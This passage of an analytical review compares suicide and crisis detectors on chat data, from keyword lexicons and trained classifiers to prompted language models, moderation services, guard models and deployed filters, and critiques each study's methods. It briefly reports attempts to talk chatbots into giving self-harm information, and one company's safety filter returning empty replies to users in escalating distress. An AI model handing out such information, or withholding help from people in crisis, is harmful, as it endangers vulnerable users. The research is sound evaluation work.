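The two models have nearly equal AUC but very different recall, largely because recall depends on the threshold. The word-count model ranked the chats almost as well as the transformer did, but fewer of its scores were high enough to raise a flag, so a lower threshold would close part of the recall gap.

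A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that each model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for the higher-risk chats and one for the rest. The AUC then fixes the distance d between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and the recall at any false-flag rate f follows from d:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

recall = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.882 gives a d of 1.67. If the word-count model wrongly flagged 7.1% of lower-risk chats, as the transformer did, its recall would be about 58%. The same formula gives 65% for the transformer, slightly above its measured 62%. At equal false-alarm rates, the gap is therefore probably around five percentage points rather than 22. This estimate is rough because real scores rarely follow exact bell curves and, in a sample this small, one chat changes recall by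 more than a percentage point.

The SafeUT transformer is built on RoBERTa, a network from 2019, so this test is a poor guide to what learned classifiers can do now. Its results for word counts are less dated, because that method has hardly changed since.

### When reviewers reread the errors

The best version of the SafeUT transformer classified 65 test chats differently from the counsellors, with 32 apparent misses and 33 apparent false alarms. Four reviewers reread all 65 and judged 15 of the misses (46.9%) to be lower risk and 20 of the false alarms (about 60%) to be higher risk, matching the model's labels. Three quarters of the misses contained some talk of suicide, but in 62.5% of them the client's original concern had eased by the end.

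The model caught about 56 of the 88 chats that counsellors rated higher risk, a recall of about 64%. If the reviewers were right, 15 chats should be removed from the misses and 20 added to the correct flags, which raises recall to 76 out of 93, or 82%.

That figure is too high. The reviewers reread only the disagreements, so any chat that the counsellor and the model both got wrong still counts as correct. Nobody reread the word-count model's errors, and doing so might have raised its score as well. Counsellors also sometimes know things that aren't in the transcript, such as what the client said in earlier chats.

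Another problem is that both models use the counsellor's messages as input, along with the other person's. A counsellor who suspects danger asks about plans and pills, then labels the conversation, so a classifier can score well partly by detecting the counsellor's worry. Chatbot conversations don't provide that clue because they have no counsellor.

Some evidence for this comes from a separate experiment by Low and colleagues. They trained a model to distinguish Crisis Text Line conversations that led to a request for emergency services from those in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan. The two most important features were mentions of lethal means and of overdoses. Next, in order, were the ratio of the texter's words to the counsellor's, mentions of police and prison, and the number of messages the counsellor sent. Mentions of police and prison may have ranked highly because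 some counsellors had already begun to discuss sending help.

### A clinical lexicon against language models

In their main comparison, Low and colleagues tested two lexicons, a similarity method and several language models. The first lexicon was LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a general-purpose tool with 117 categories such as family and anger. The second was the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which GPT-4 Turbo drafted and clinicians checked. For each lexicon, they trained a logistic regression to weight its categories.

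Counsellors at Crisis Text Line had tagged each conversation with issues such as suicide, bullying or grief. For each of the 13 most common issues, the researchers assembled 4,000 conversations for training and 600 for testing. Half had only that issue, and the other half were about something else. The researchers also collected posts from 11 Reddit forums for a second task, recognising which forum a post came from. Because the Reddit posts were public, they could send them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which run on outside companies' servers. For the private conversations they used Gemma, which they could run on their own machines.

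The table shows the average AUC across issues.

| Detector | Training examples per issue | Crisis Text Line | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 100 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| LIWC | 300 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| LIWC | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Similarity to many listed phrases | None | 0.82 | 0.83 |
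| Gemma 2B | None | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Gemma 7B | None | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | Not tested | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | None | Not tested | 0.91 |

With 4,000 training examples, the Suicide Risk Lexicon had the highest average on both datasets. With 100 or 300 examples, it scored below Gemma 7B on the crisis conversations and below both commercial models on Reddit. On these numbers, a service with only a few hundred labelled conversations would have done better to prompt a language model. The benefit of a specialist vocabulary is clearer, since the clinical lexicon beat the general one at every training size.

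The Reddit comparison probably favours the lexicon. A post in the depression forum may talk mostly about anxiety, and a language model that labels it as anxiety gets no credit. A classifier trained on thousands of posts from each forum can learn what people tend to post there. The language models also scored slightly lower because their badly formatted answers were replaced with random scores, and the lexicon's lead over GPT-4o was only 0.02.

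GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old. Low and colleagues write that language models already dominate other methods, and they recommend lexicons mainly where people need to understand the decision, or where cost, privacy or a lack of data rules out the alternatives. Their results weaken the case for using lexicons when data is scarce, since the lexicon did worst when it had few labels.

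The averages also combine widely varying results. Across the Crisis Text Line issues, the clinical lexicon's AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 and Gemma 7B's from 0.62 to 0.90. The task was to tell one kind of crisis from another on evenly split sets. A detector that separates grief from bullying well may still struggle to find 500 crises among 100,000 mostly ordinary messages.

### Obvious phrases and where they came from

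The lexicon also seems to do better in the same researchers' test of obvious phrases, described earlier. In the Reddit part of the study, the trained Suicide Risk Lexicon recognised an average of 98% of the phrases, compared with 94% for GPT-4o, 91% for Gemini and 88% for LIWC.

But this result is partly circular, like the similarity method's, because the phrases came from the Suicide Risk Lexicon. GPT-4o had not been given the list and still scored within four points. A fair comparison would need phrases written by clinicians who had not seen the lexicon.

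The lexicon's misses are more surprising. On its worst Reddit topic it recognised only 78%, the same as Gemini's worst and below GPT-4o's 85%. If training gives a category little weight, the detector can find a phrase in its own list and still not flag it, which can't happen with a plain phrase list. The similarity method recognised every phrase in the crisis-line version of the test but only 84% on Reddit.

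The test also measures only recall, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Gemma 2B recognised 92% of the obvious phrases, yet its AUC on real conversations was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding harmless phrases with the same words, such as "my essay on anorexia", would expose indiscriminate flagging.

### A gap that thresholds cannot explain

Thresholds may explain much of the SafeUT gap, but they do not explain the gap found in a larger Israeli study. In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) compared detectors on 17,654 Hebrew chats from Sahar, a crisis hotline. Trained volunteers had labelled about 17.5% of the chats as suicidal, meaning the person expressed thoughts of ending their life. Three psychologists relabelled 600 chats without seeing the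 original labels, and agreement was good (kappa = 0.73).

The team wrote a lexicon of 20 categories, such as hopelessness and past suicide attempts, taking the wording from theories of suicide, standard questionnaires and 200 suicidal chats. The lexicon detector counts the matches in each category, then uses a learned classifier made of many small decision trees to turn the counts into a decision. The main competitor, SR-BERT, is a transformer that reads each message and then the sequence of messages.

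The first two columns of figures below show the study's results on a test set of about 2,650 chats. The other three show those results applied to 1,000 chats, of which 175 are suicidal.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon counts with a classifier | 55% | 67% | 96 | 79 | 47 |
| Earlier transformer | 60% | 71% | 106 | 69 | 43 |
| SR-BERT | 73% | 68% | 128 | 47 | 59 |
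| SR-BERT with lexicon training | 78% | 69% | 137 | 38 | 62 |

The lexicon detector and the best transformer have almost the same precision, but per 1,000 chats the transformer finds 41 more suicidal people and raises 15 more false alarms. Lowering the lexicon detector's threshold would raise its recall but would normally reduce its precision. If a miss counts as 20 penalty points and a false alarm as one, the lexicon detector totals 1,627 points and the best transformer 822.

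But the lexicon detector was at a disadvantage because its classifier received only five numbers for a 40-minute chat. The researchers used five broad category counts because these worked better on their tuning data than all 20. A detector that kept separate counts for individual phrases might have done better. The reported AUCs, 0.77 for the lexicon detector and 0.92 for the best transformer, are less informative than the recall figures. The lexicon detector's yes-or-no flags alone would give an AUC of about 0.75, so its underlying scores added very little.

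### Using a lexicon to train a transformer

The model in the last row of the table combines a lexicon with a learned classifier in a different way. Grimland and colleagues first hid parts of each chat and trained SR-BERT to use the rest to predict the lexicon's category counts for the whole chat. This taught the model which kinds of language the psychologists considered important. They then trained it on the suicide labels. Recall rose from 73% to 78% with no loss of precision.

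The lexicon's phrases shaped the model's parameters during training, but they don't make the finished model any more readable. A reviewer can't trace a particular flag back to an entry in the list.

Grimland and colleagues also describe their work as opening the "black box". They base this on a separate logistic regression that related the lexicon's categories to the volunteers' labels. Language about hopelessness roughly doubled the odds of a suicidal label, and past suicide attempts raised them by about 70%. Mentions of bullying lowered the odds by about 20%, perhaps because many of those callers wanted help with the bullying itself. These are useful facts about callers to the hotline, but they do not explain SR-BERT's decisions, because the transformer could be relying on something else.

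The best weights may also differ between callers. Grimland, Liberman and colleagues studied chats from the same hotline in a follow-up paper, *Explainable AI for Suicide Risk Detection*. When they divided callers by age, loneliness predicted suicidal thoughts only among those aged 41 and over.

In a later project, even a long list of exact phrases matched few messages. Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, searched 150 of the hotline's chats for the lexicon's phrases, which by then numbered more than 4,000. Volunteers had tagged all of these chats as containing suicidal thoughts. The search linked callers' messages to lexicon categories 846 times, or fewer than six times per chat on average, although the chats contained 5,325 messages from callers and counsellors combined. That may be enough to judge a whole conversation, but a detector that reads one message at a time would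 find no match in most of them.

### Taking away the explicit words

A transformer's high recall might come from the same explicit phrases that a keyword list would catch. To test this, the SR-BERT team removed every test chat that contained any of 67 explicit terms, such as "commit suicide", "cut wrists" and "wish to die". A detector that matched only those terms would have zero recall on the remaining chats.

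The team used the F2 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

On all the test chats, SR-BERT had an F2 of 0.76 with lexicon training and 0.72 without it. Without the explicit chats, these scores fell to about 0.53 and 0.35. So the transformer depended on explicit language, or on things that accompany it, but it still found many suicidal people who used none of the listed terms. Learning from the psychologists' broader vocabulary helped most in chats without those terms.

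Part of the fall occurs because chats with explicit terms are more likely to be suicidal, so removing them lowers the base rate, and with it precision and F2. Differences in base rate also complicate another of the team's tests, which grouped chats by how much of their language matched the psychologists' lexicon. F2 was higher for chats with more matches, which the team took as a sign that the model relies on those words when they are available. But AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, was slightly higher for chats with fewer matches, so the model may have been just as good at ranking chats that contained little of the lexicon's language.

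The team then tried to separate imminent danger from suicidal thoughts in general, though only 172 of the labelled chats involved imminent danger. In their two-stage system, SR-BERT first picks out the suicidal chats, and a second model sorts those into general and imminent risk. The system identified 39% of the imminent cases. Recall rose to 61% when the team rebalanced the second model's training data and added copies of the imminent chats in which one lexicon phrase was swapped for another from the same category. For example, "The rope is waiting for me" could become "The gun is ready for me".

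Those percentages correspond to 9 and 14 chats out of 23, so each chat changes recall by more than four percentage points. When the improved system missed an imminent case, it always classified the chat as general suicidal risk instead, so a counsellor would still have received a less urgent warning.

An expert also read 70 of the system's errors. In some of these chats, the conversation covered many topics or the caller only hinted at their state of mind. Errors on imminent cases were mostly short chats in which the caller suddenly disconnected. A phrase list would probably struggle with these too, since they contain very little text to match.

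### Moderation services and newer language models

More recent papers test newer models but tend to leave out the phrase list. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) compared OpenAI's moderation service, which flags content that breaks platform rules, with prompted language models and several trained baselines. They used 516 posts from Reddit's SuicideWatch forum. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels: no clear personal risk, passive suicidal thoughts or distress, active thoughts with signs such as a chosen method, and a past or imminent attempt.

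The table gives two scores based on F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. The first measures how well a detector separates the two more severe levels from the two milder ones. The second averages the F1 scores for all four levels.

| Detector | Severe or milder | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained on the other posts | 0.858 | 0.400 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.860 | 0.395 |
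| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.855 | 0.498 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.836 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.789 | 0.505 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.773 | 0.520 |

On the simpler task, a word-count model matched the moderation service and beat every prompted language model. But 65% of the posts belonged to the two severe levels, so a program that rated every post as severe would score 0.787, about the same as GPT-5.5 and higher than Claude Fable 5. This makes the scores of 0.86 less impressive. Detectors that flag too much also score well on a set with so many severe posts.

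On the four-level task, the language models were clearly better. The word-count model never chose the level for passive thoughts, which had only 54 examples. The moderation service put too many posts in the top level, including 69 of the 123 that the psychiatrist had placed just below it. Confusing the levels matters a great deal when a service sends some people a helpline number and others an ambulance, but it might not matter when the service only decides whether to show a banner.

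Krishnan and colleagues attribute the language models' advantage to the clinical instructions in the prompt, but acknowledge that their experiment can't establish this because they did not run the same models with a generic prompt. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the labelling rules and the prompt. Both were written before labelling began, but a model that follows one person's instructions is still likely to agree with that person's labels. Two other psychiatrists checked 20 of the posts and never differed by more than one level, but the other 496 were labelled by one psychiatrist alone.

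Extra computation did not reliably help. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out its reasoning first, its four-level score on the Reddit posts fell from 0.562 to 0.435. A majority vote of three models scored 0.542, below the best of the three. On a second dataset, 405 short sentences written by a clinician, written reasoning improved Haiku's accuracy from 72% to 77%. Nearly half of these sentences had nothing to do with suicide. The moderation service scored at most 0.43 on them for separating severe from milder cases, while flagging every sentence as severe would have scored 0.50.

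Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested ten arrangements, all built from language models. Their preferred design asks a model the same question repeatedly until one answer is clearly ahead. If none is, the case moves to another model and eventually to a person. On 161 labelled chatbot responses, this reduced the share of safe responses wrongly flagged from 15.9% to 9.5%, while the rate of misses stayed similar.

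Both error rates exclude the cases that went to a person, which are likely to be the hardest. The sample is so small that the improvement amounts to ten responses at most. The study included no keyword rule, so it can't show whether a much simpler detector would have handled the easy cases equally well.

### Why the keyword baseline is hard to add

The third recent paper, *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (Chhetri, Dutta and Das, 2026), used a keyword list only to collect its data. The researchers gathered 8,346 posts containing suicide-related terms from the social network Bluesky. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, labelled each post as suicidal or not, and the researchers trained a range of transformers on those labels.

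Two people then labelled 276 of the posts and settled any disagreements. Against their labels, Llama had a precision of 95% but a recall of only 55%, because it missed 29 of the 65 suicidal posts. On a second collection, about mental health in general, it caught 42 of 43 genuine personal disclosures but wrongly flagged 110 other posts, many of them general discussion, advocacy or figures of speech. A classifier trained on Llama's labels would tend to learn both kinds of error, and would score well for repeating them if it were tested against the same labels.

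Llama's recall on the whole suicide collection is probably higher than 55%. Posts that Llama labelled suicidal made up 26% of the collection but only 14% of the human-checked sample. If the researchers chose posts at random within each label, correcting for this difference raises Llama's recall to about 73%. The same correction suggests that about 34% of the posts collected with the keyword list were really suicidal. This precision is roughly twice that of the 62 phrases Burnap and colleagues used to collect tweets, although the definitions and platforms differ.

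Researchers cannot measure the list's recall from this collection. Every post contains at least one of the search terms, so a detector using the same list would flag them all and appear to miss none. Suicidal posts with none of the terms never entered the data. Any dataset gathered by keyword has this flaw, which also makes learned classifiers look better or worse than they would on ordinary traffic, since nobody tests them on wording the list misses.

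Krishnan and colleagues avoided the problem by browsing the SuicideWatch forum instead of searching it, but their posts came entirely from people already discussing suicide. A phrase list that flagged every mention of suicide would look useless there, even if it worked well on everyday messages. Both flaws are smaller in the hotline and crisis-line datasets, because people contacted those services about many kinds of trouble and counsellors labelled the conversations regardless of the words people used. Researchers who hold such data could run a plain phrase list over it in minutes and report its recall and precision next to those of the learned models.

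## Tests with written messages and clinical vignettes

Researchers often write their own test messages because real ones rarely contain the exact comparison they want, such as the same sentence with and without "not". If a detector flags only one version, and the same one when the test is repeated, the change in wording caused the different result.

Written tests cannot show how often each wording occurs in practice. Suppose a detector catches 98% of explicit statements and 40% of indirect ones. Its recall is 92% on a test where nine in ten crises are explicit, and 57% on one where three in ten are. The test's writers choose that mix and the base rate, which is often 50%. By contrast, in *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and they found suicidal or self-injury content in six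 (1%).

### Pairs of similar sentences

The method of testing one feature of language at a time is well developed for hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) groups 3,728 short test cases into 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, so "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants". To choose the features, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

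Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on four learned classifiers. Two were copies of BERT, an early transformer, which the researchers had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each classified correctly.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
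|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate: "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed | Harmless | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Hate with spaces inside words: "k i l l" | Hateful | 44% | 38% | 74% | 23% |

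Perspective caught almost all the explicit hate but also wrongly flagged almost all the negated hate, as a phrase list with no negation rule would. Training on examples evidently does not guarantee that a classifier will learn more than keywords. However, three of the four classifiers distinguished hateful swearing from harmless swearing.

SiftNinja scored 96% on negated hate because it hardly ever flagged anything. It flagged only 9% of the hateful cases in the whole suite, so its high score on these harmless sentences isn't evidence of understanding. Checking both the hateful and the harmless sentence in each pair reveals this problem.

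The researchers also built sentences that were identical except for the group they named. BERT A classified 35% of these correctly when the group was women and between 69% and 74% for each of the other six groups. BERT B did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. The two models have the same design, so their different weak spots are probably due to the tweets they were trained on.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the detector lacks one particular weakness. The scores also depend on thresholds, such as the 50% cutoff they used for Perspective.

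### The same idea on newer models

The classifiers in that study are now outdated, but researchers still use its test sentences. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the errors of three language models that were given a written definition of hate speech. On negated hate, Llama-3 was wrong 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%, compared with 87% to 96% for BERT and Perspective. Sentences that quote hate to condemn it remained as hard as before, and the three models misjudged 77% to 94% of them. A crisis detector has the same difficulty when someone pastes in a friend's alarming message and asks what to do.

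*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies the suite to four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It sorts the sentences into 600 pairs in which the edit should change the label and 1,446 in which it should not. A detector that reacts to a keyword regardless of context will fail pairs of the first kind, and one that treats groups differently will fail pairs of the second.

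XSTest is a common test for guard models, the classifiers that screen what goes into and out of a chatbot. It includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a far smaller model scored an F1 of 0.93 on XSTest and beat two versions of Llama Guard, a widely used guard model. Good learned detectors therefore no longer have serious trouble with figures of speech that cause false alarms in a simple phrase list. But XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately misleading, so 4.8% is not an estimate of false alarms in ordinary traffic. XSTest also focuses on dangerous requests, so it may not show how well a model detects distress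 in a person who requests nothing.

Rewording the input can expose unreliable chatbots as well as unreliable classifiers. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from prompts that test a claim in a model's documentation, generates variations and compares the answers. In one example, the model was inconsistent in refusing versions of the same prompt. The same procedure could test a company's published statement about when a crisis banner appears.

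A test suite for crisis messages could pair "I want to die" with "I don't want to die", "my brother wants to die" and "I could die of embarrassment", then repeat each with typing errors. Low and colleagues' test of obvious phrases included only phrases that a detector should flag.

### Verily's simulated crises

Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's safety filter, a language model with clinical instructions, on 1,800 separate simulated messages instead of pairs. Of these, 900 were crises, covering eight types of trouble and mixtures of them. The researchers compared the filter with NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail and OpenAI's moderation model, then ran all three on the 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset. The precision figures are projections for a service where 2% of messages are crises.

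| Test set and detector | Recall | Specificity | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 71.6% |
| Simulated: NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6.0% |
| Simulated: OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA's messages: Verily | 98.2% | 85.9% | 12.4% |
| NVIDIA's messages: NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 14.0% |
| NVIDIA's messages: OpenAI | 88.2% | 89.9% | 15.1% |

OpenAI's model is built on GPT-4o, but it missed 523 of the 900 simulated crises, largely because OpenAI designed it for a different purpose. It looks for 13 kinds of content that break platform rules, and these don't include neglect or psychosis. The model flagged 92% of the messages about violence towards others, but only 21% of those about psychosis and 10% of those about neglect. A phrase list with a section on neglect might well do better on the neglect messages than this more sophisticated model.

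The model also missed 41 of 126 messages about suicide, which its categories do cover, so poor fit doesn't explain all of its misses. The study used the model's yes-or-no flag, and a lower threshold might have caught some of these messages. On NVIDIA's messages, which focus on suicide and self-harm, the model's recall was 88%.

OpenAI's model has the highest projected precision of the three on the simulated set, at 89.5%. But if a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, it would collect about 23,300 penalty points in 100,000 messages with a 2% base rate, nearly all from misses, compared with about 1,200 for Verily's filter. The 89.5% is also based on a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages, and a second would have lowered it to about 79%.

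The projected precision of Verily's filter fell from 72% on the simulated messages to 12% on NVIDIA's dataset. The filter wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless messages in the simulated set and 56 of the 397 in NVIDIA's. The simulated harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance, diet and test results, and few would resemble a crisis. Nelson and colleagues took the NVIDIA messages from material on suicide and self-harm, so the harmless ones were probably harder to distinguish from real danger. A service's actual precision would depend on how many such borderline messages its users send.

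Recall has a similar problem, because only about 80 of the 900 simulated crises were ambiguous and the rest stated the risk outright. The filter missed nine crises. If all nine were ambiguous, it caught only 89% of the ambiguous ones, and on a service where half the crises were ambiguous, its overall recall would be about 94% instead of 99%.

Nelson and colleagues did not run a keyword list on either set. Many crises in the simulated set were worded like "I want to kill myself" and many harmless messages were about appointments, so even a short list might have scored well on it. The study therefore shows that a purpose-built language model can beat two general guardrails at this task, but not how much it improves on a simple rule. Eight of the nine authors, including both clinicians who labelled the simulated messages, work for Verily and own shares in it. The company also paid for the research.

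In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,003 prompts that express suicide, self-harm or distress indirectly, using sources from Singapore and public datasets. The prompts represent counselling chats, forum posts, searches and triage. Indirect language was scarce in Verily's test, so a keyword list and an instructed model would probably differ much more on these prompts than on Verily's messages.

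### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the service should display a banner linking to crisis hotlines when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the banner that month with clinical vignettes (short invented case histories).

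Seven of their scenarios involved suicidal thoughts. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers ran 16 variants of each version, changing the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 224 replies. The last two columns show how many of the 16 variants triggered the banner.

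| Scenario | Method named | Symptoms and history only | With vital signs and lab results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with an identified method | Yes | 16 | 0 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| New suicidal thoughts after losing a job | No | 0 | 0 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | No | 7 | 16 |
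| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | No | 0 | 0 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | No | 0 | 2 |

When users expressed active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) if they named a method and in 23 of 96 (24%) if they did not. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

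The counts only weakly support a general inversion. All 23 banners in the group without a method came from the antidepressant scenario, which the researchers titled "passive" but counted as active. Without that scenario, the banner appeared in 2 of 96 replies where no method was named, and the order reverses. The 16 variants of each scenario are nearly identical, so the study has at most seven independent cases rather than 224.

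It is much clearer that the banner was usually missing, as it failed to appear in 183 of the 224 replies. Four scenarios never triggered it, including two in which the user named a method. The best evidence of erratic behaviour comes from the first scenario, where the banner appeared in every reply to the version without medical data and in no reply to the version with it. In the antidepressant scenario, the banner appeared more often with medical data, so the data does not simply switch it off. The versions with data also had extra headings and a sentence about results arriving in a patient portal, and the study cannot show which of these additions mattered.

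OpenAI has not published how the banner works, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule or a learned model failed. A phrase list that searched the whole message should give the same result after someone adds blood-test results, provided the rest of the wording stays the same, so a plain list is a less likely cause. But the system could still apply a list after a classifier decides whether a message is about mental health or laboratory results. A language model that gave too much weight to the medical data could also produce the same pattern.

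DHInsights reports that OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for longer conversations with follow-up questions. The researchers replied that a tool that underestimates urgency when given clear, structured information is unlikely to do better with incomplete descriptions from real patients. Both arguments concern the tool's medical advice. A longer conversation might give the banner more chances to appear, but someone who has already named a method should not need to say more to trigger it.

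The advice was often better than the banner. In the main part of the study, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in only 1 of 64 replies to clear-cut psychiatric cases. A chatbot can evidently give reasonable advice even when a separate safety feature does not activate.

### Recognising distress and responding to it

A chatbot can also recognise distress but reply poorly. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) measured recognition and response separately, using messages sampled from 12 public mental-health datasets, some of them synthetic. In the first part, three language models and four experts sorted 206 messages into six types of crisis or "no crisis". In the second, five models replied to 2,044 other messages without special instructions, and a language model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

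GPT-4o mini was the best of the three at recognition, with an average kappa of 0.65 against the experts. The experts agreed less with one another, at 0.55. When one expert identified an anxiety crisis, another found no crisis about half the time. GPT-4o mini also rated the replies of all five models, and its own had the lowest average rating. On messages with suicidal thoughts, 27% of its replies fell in the middle of the scale, where a typical reply shows some care but omits a safety step such as a crisis line.

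Harmful replies were rare overall, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-5 nano to 2.8% for Grok 4 Fast. But on messages about self-harm, Grok 4 Fast's rate was 17.5%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 nano. All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The rates are also approximate, because the judge scored within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the two humans scored within one point of each other 95% of the time.

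Some older tests are now so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Stamatis and colleagues tested seven models on a published set of plainly dangerous requests and a set of attempts to talk a chatbot into giving self-harm information, and all seven behaved safely nearly every time. Both sets mainly reward models for withholding harmful answers, which is only part of what a person in distress needs.

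Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME in October 2026 on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. A study published that month by the data company Scale AI found the same. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's side. For each conversation, a clinician listed what a good reply should contain, and three language models checked the replies against that list.

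The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 replies, but 35.3% of these replies left out at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified. This share ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered nothing. If the same rate holds across the 35.3% of recognised crises with a missing step, about 2% of all recognised crises were offered no route to human help, which is far less alarming than TIME's headline.

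The typical model met 95% of the clinicians' requirements for avoiding harmful content and 83% of those for recognising the crisis, but only 46% of those for de-escalation. Its overall score was 71%. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88%, but it also wrote the longest replies, and longer replies tended to score higher. A rough adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

These recognition scores don't measure a detector's recall, which requires a record of what the detector flagged. The judges read the whole conversation but scored only the final reply, so a model that detected danger but didn't show it in that reply would be scored as missing it. The clinicians agreed least about recognition, because some wanted the reply to name the distress and others accepted a reply that only showed awareness of it.

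In the study by Rein and colleagues, one company's model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, which they attribute to a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have recorded all these empty replies as successes.

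## What deployed systems have caught and missed

A live service receives real messages, with crises occurring at their true rate, which is hard to reproduce in a test set. But nobody labels all of those messages. Staff read the messages the detector flags and can note whether each flag was right, so precision is fairly easy to measure. A missed crisis leaves no record unless someone finds it another way, so every recall figure from a live service depends on who looked for misses and how thoroughly.

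### A phrase filter and a classifier at Cerebral

The most detailed evidence comes from Cerebral, the US telehealth company that used the two-stage detector described earlier. In October 2022, Swaminathan and colleagues ran the detector on all 102,471 messages that patients sent through the company's chat system. Every ten minutes, software ran new messages through the phrase filter and then the classifier. It posted high-scoring messages to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists read them and marked each flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

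The phrase filter passed on 9,795 messages, of which about 5% were from people in crisis. With the filter alone, specialists would have had to read 316 messages a day to find the 17 or 18 from people in crisis. The classifier reduced this to about 26 messages a day, and 66% of those were from people in crisis.

The filter wrongly flagged 9% of harmless messages, the same share as the first invented detector in the worked example, but it seems to have missed few crises. Such measurements of a plain phrase list on ordinary traffic are rare.

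Cerebral's rule that one missed crisis is as bad as 20 false alarms came from asking six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid one miss. The figure of 20 was agreed in a discussion of their answers. By that measure, the month's penalty would have been about 11,100 points with no detector and between 9,300 and 9,800 with the phrase filter alone. With the filter and classifier together, it was between 600 and 1,100.

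### Two counts of the same misses

Those totals are ranges because the paper gives two counts of the crises that the filter missed. Its table of message characteristics lists 28 crises among the 92,676 messages that the filter blocked, but its error analysis lists four. The filter's published recall and precision fit the count of four. The error analysis covers 17 missed crises in all, so the classifier must have missed the other 13.

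| | If the filter missed 28 | If the filter missed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in the month | 557 | 559 |
| Recall of the filter | 95% | 99% |
| Further crises missed by the classifier | 13 | 13 |
| Recall of the whole system | 93% | 97% |

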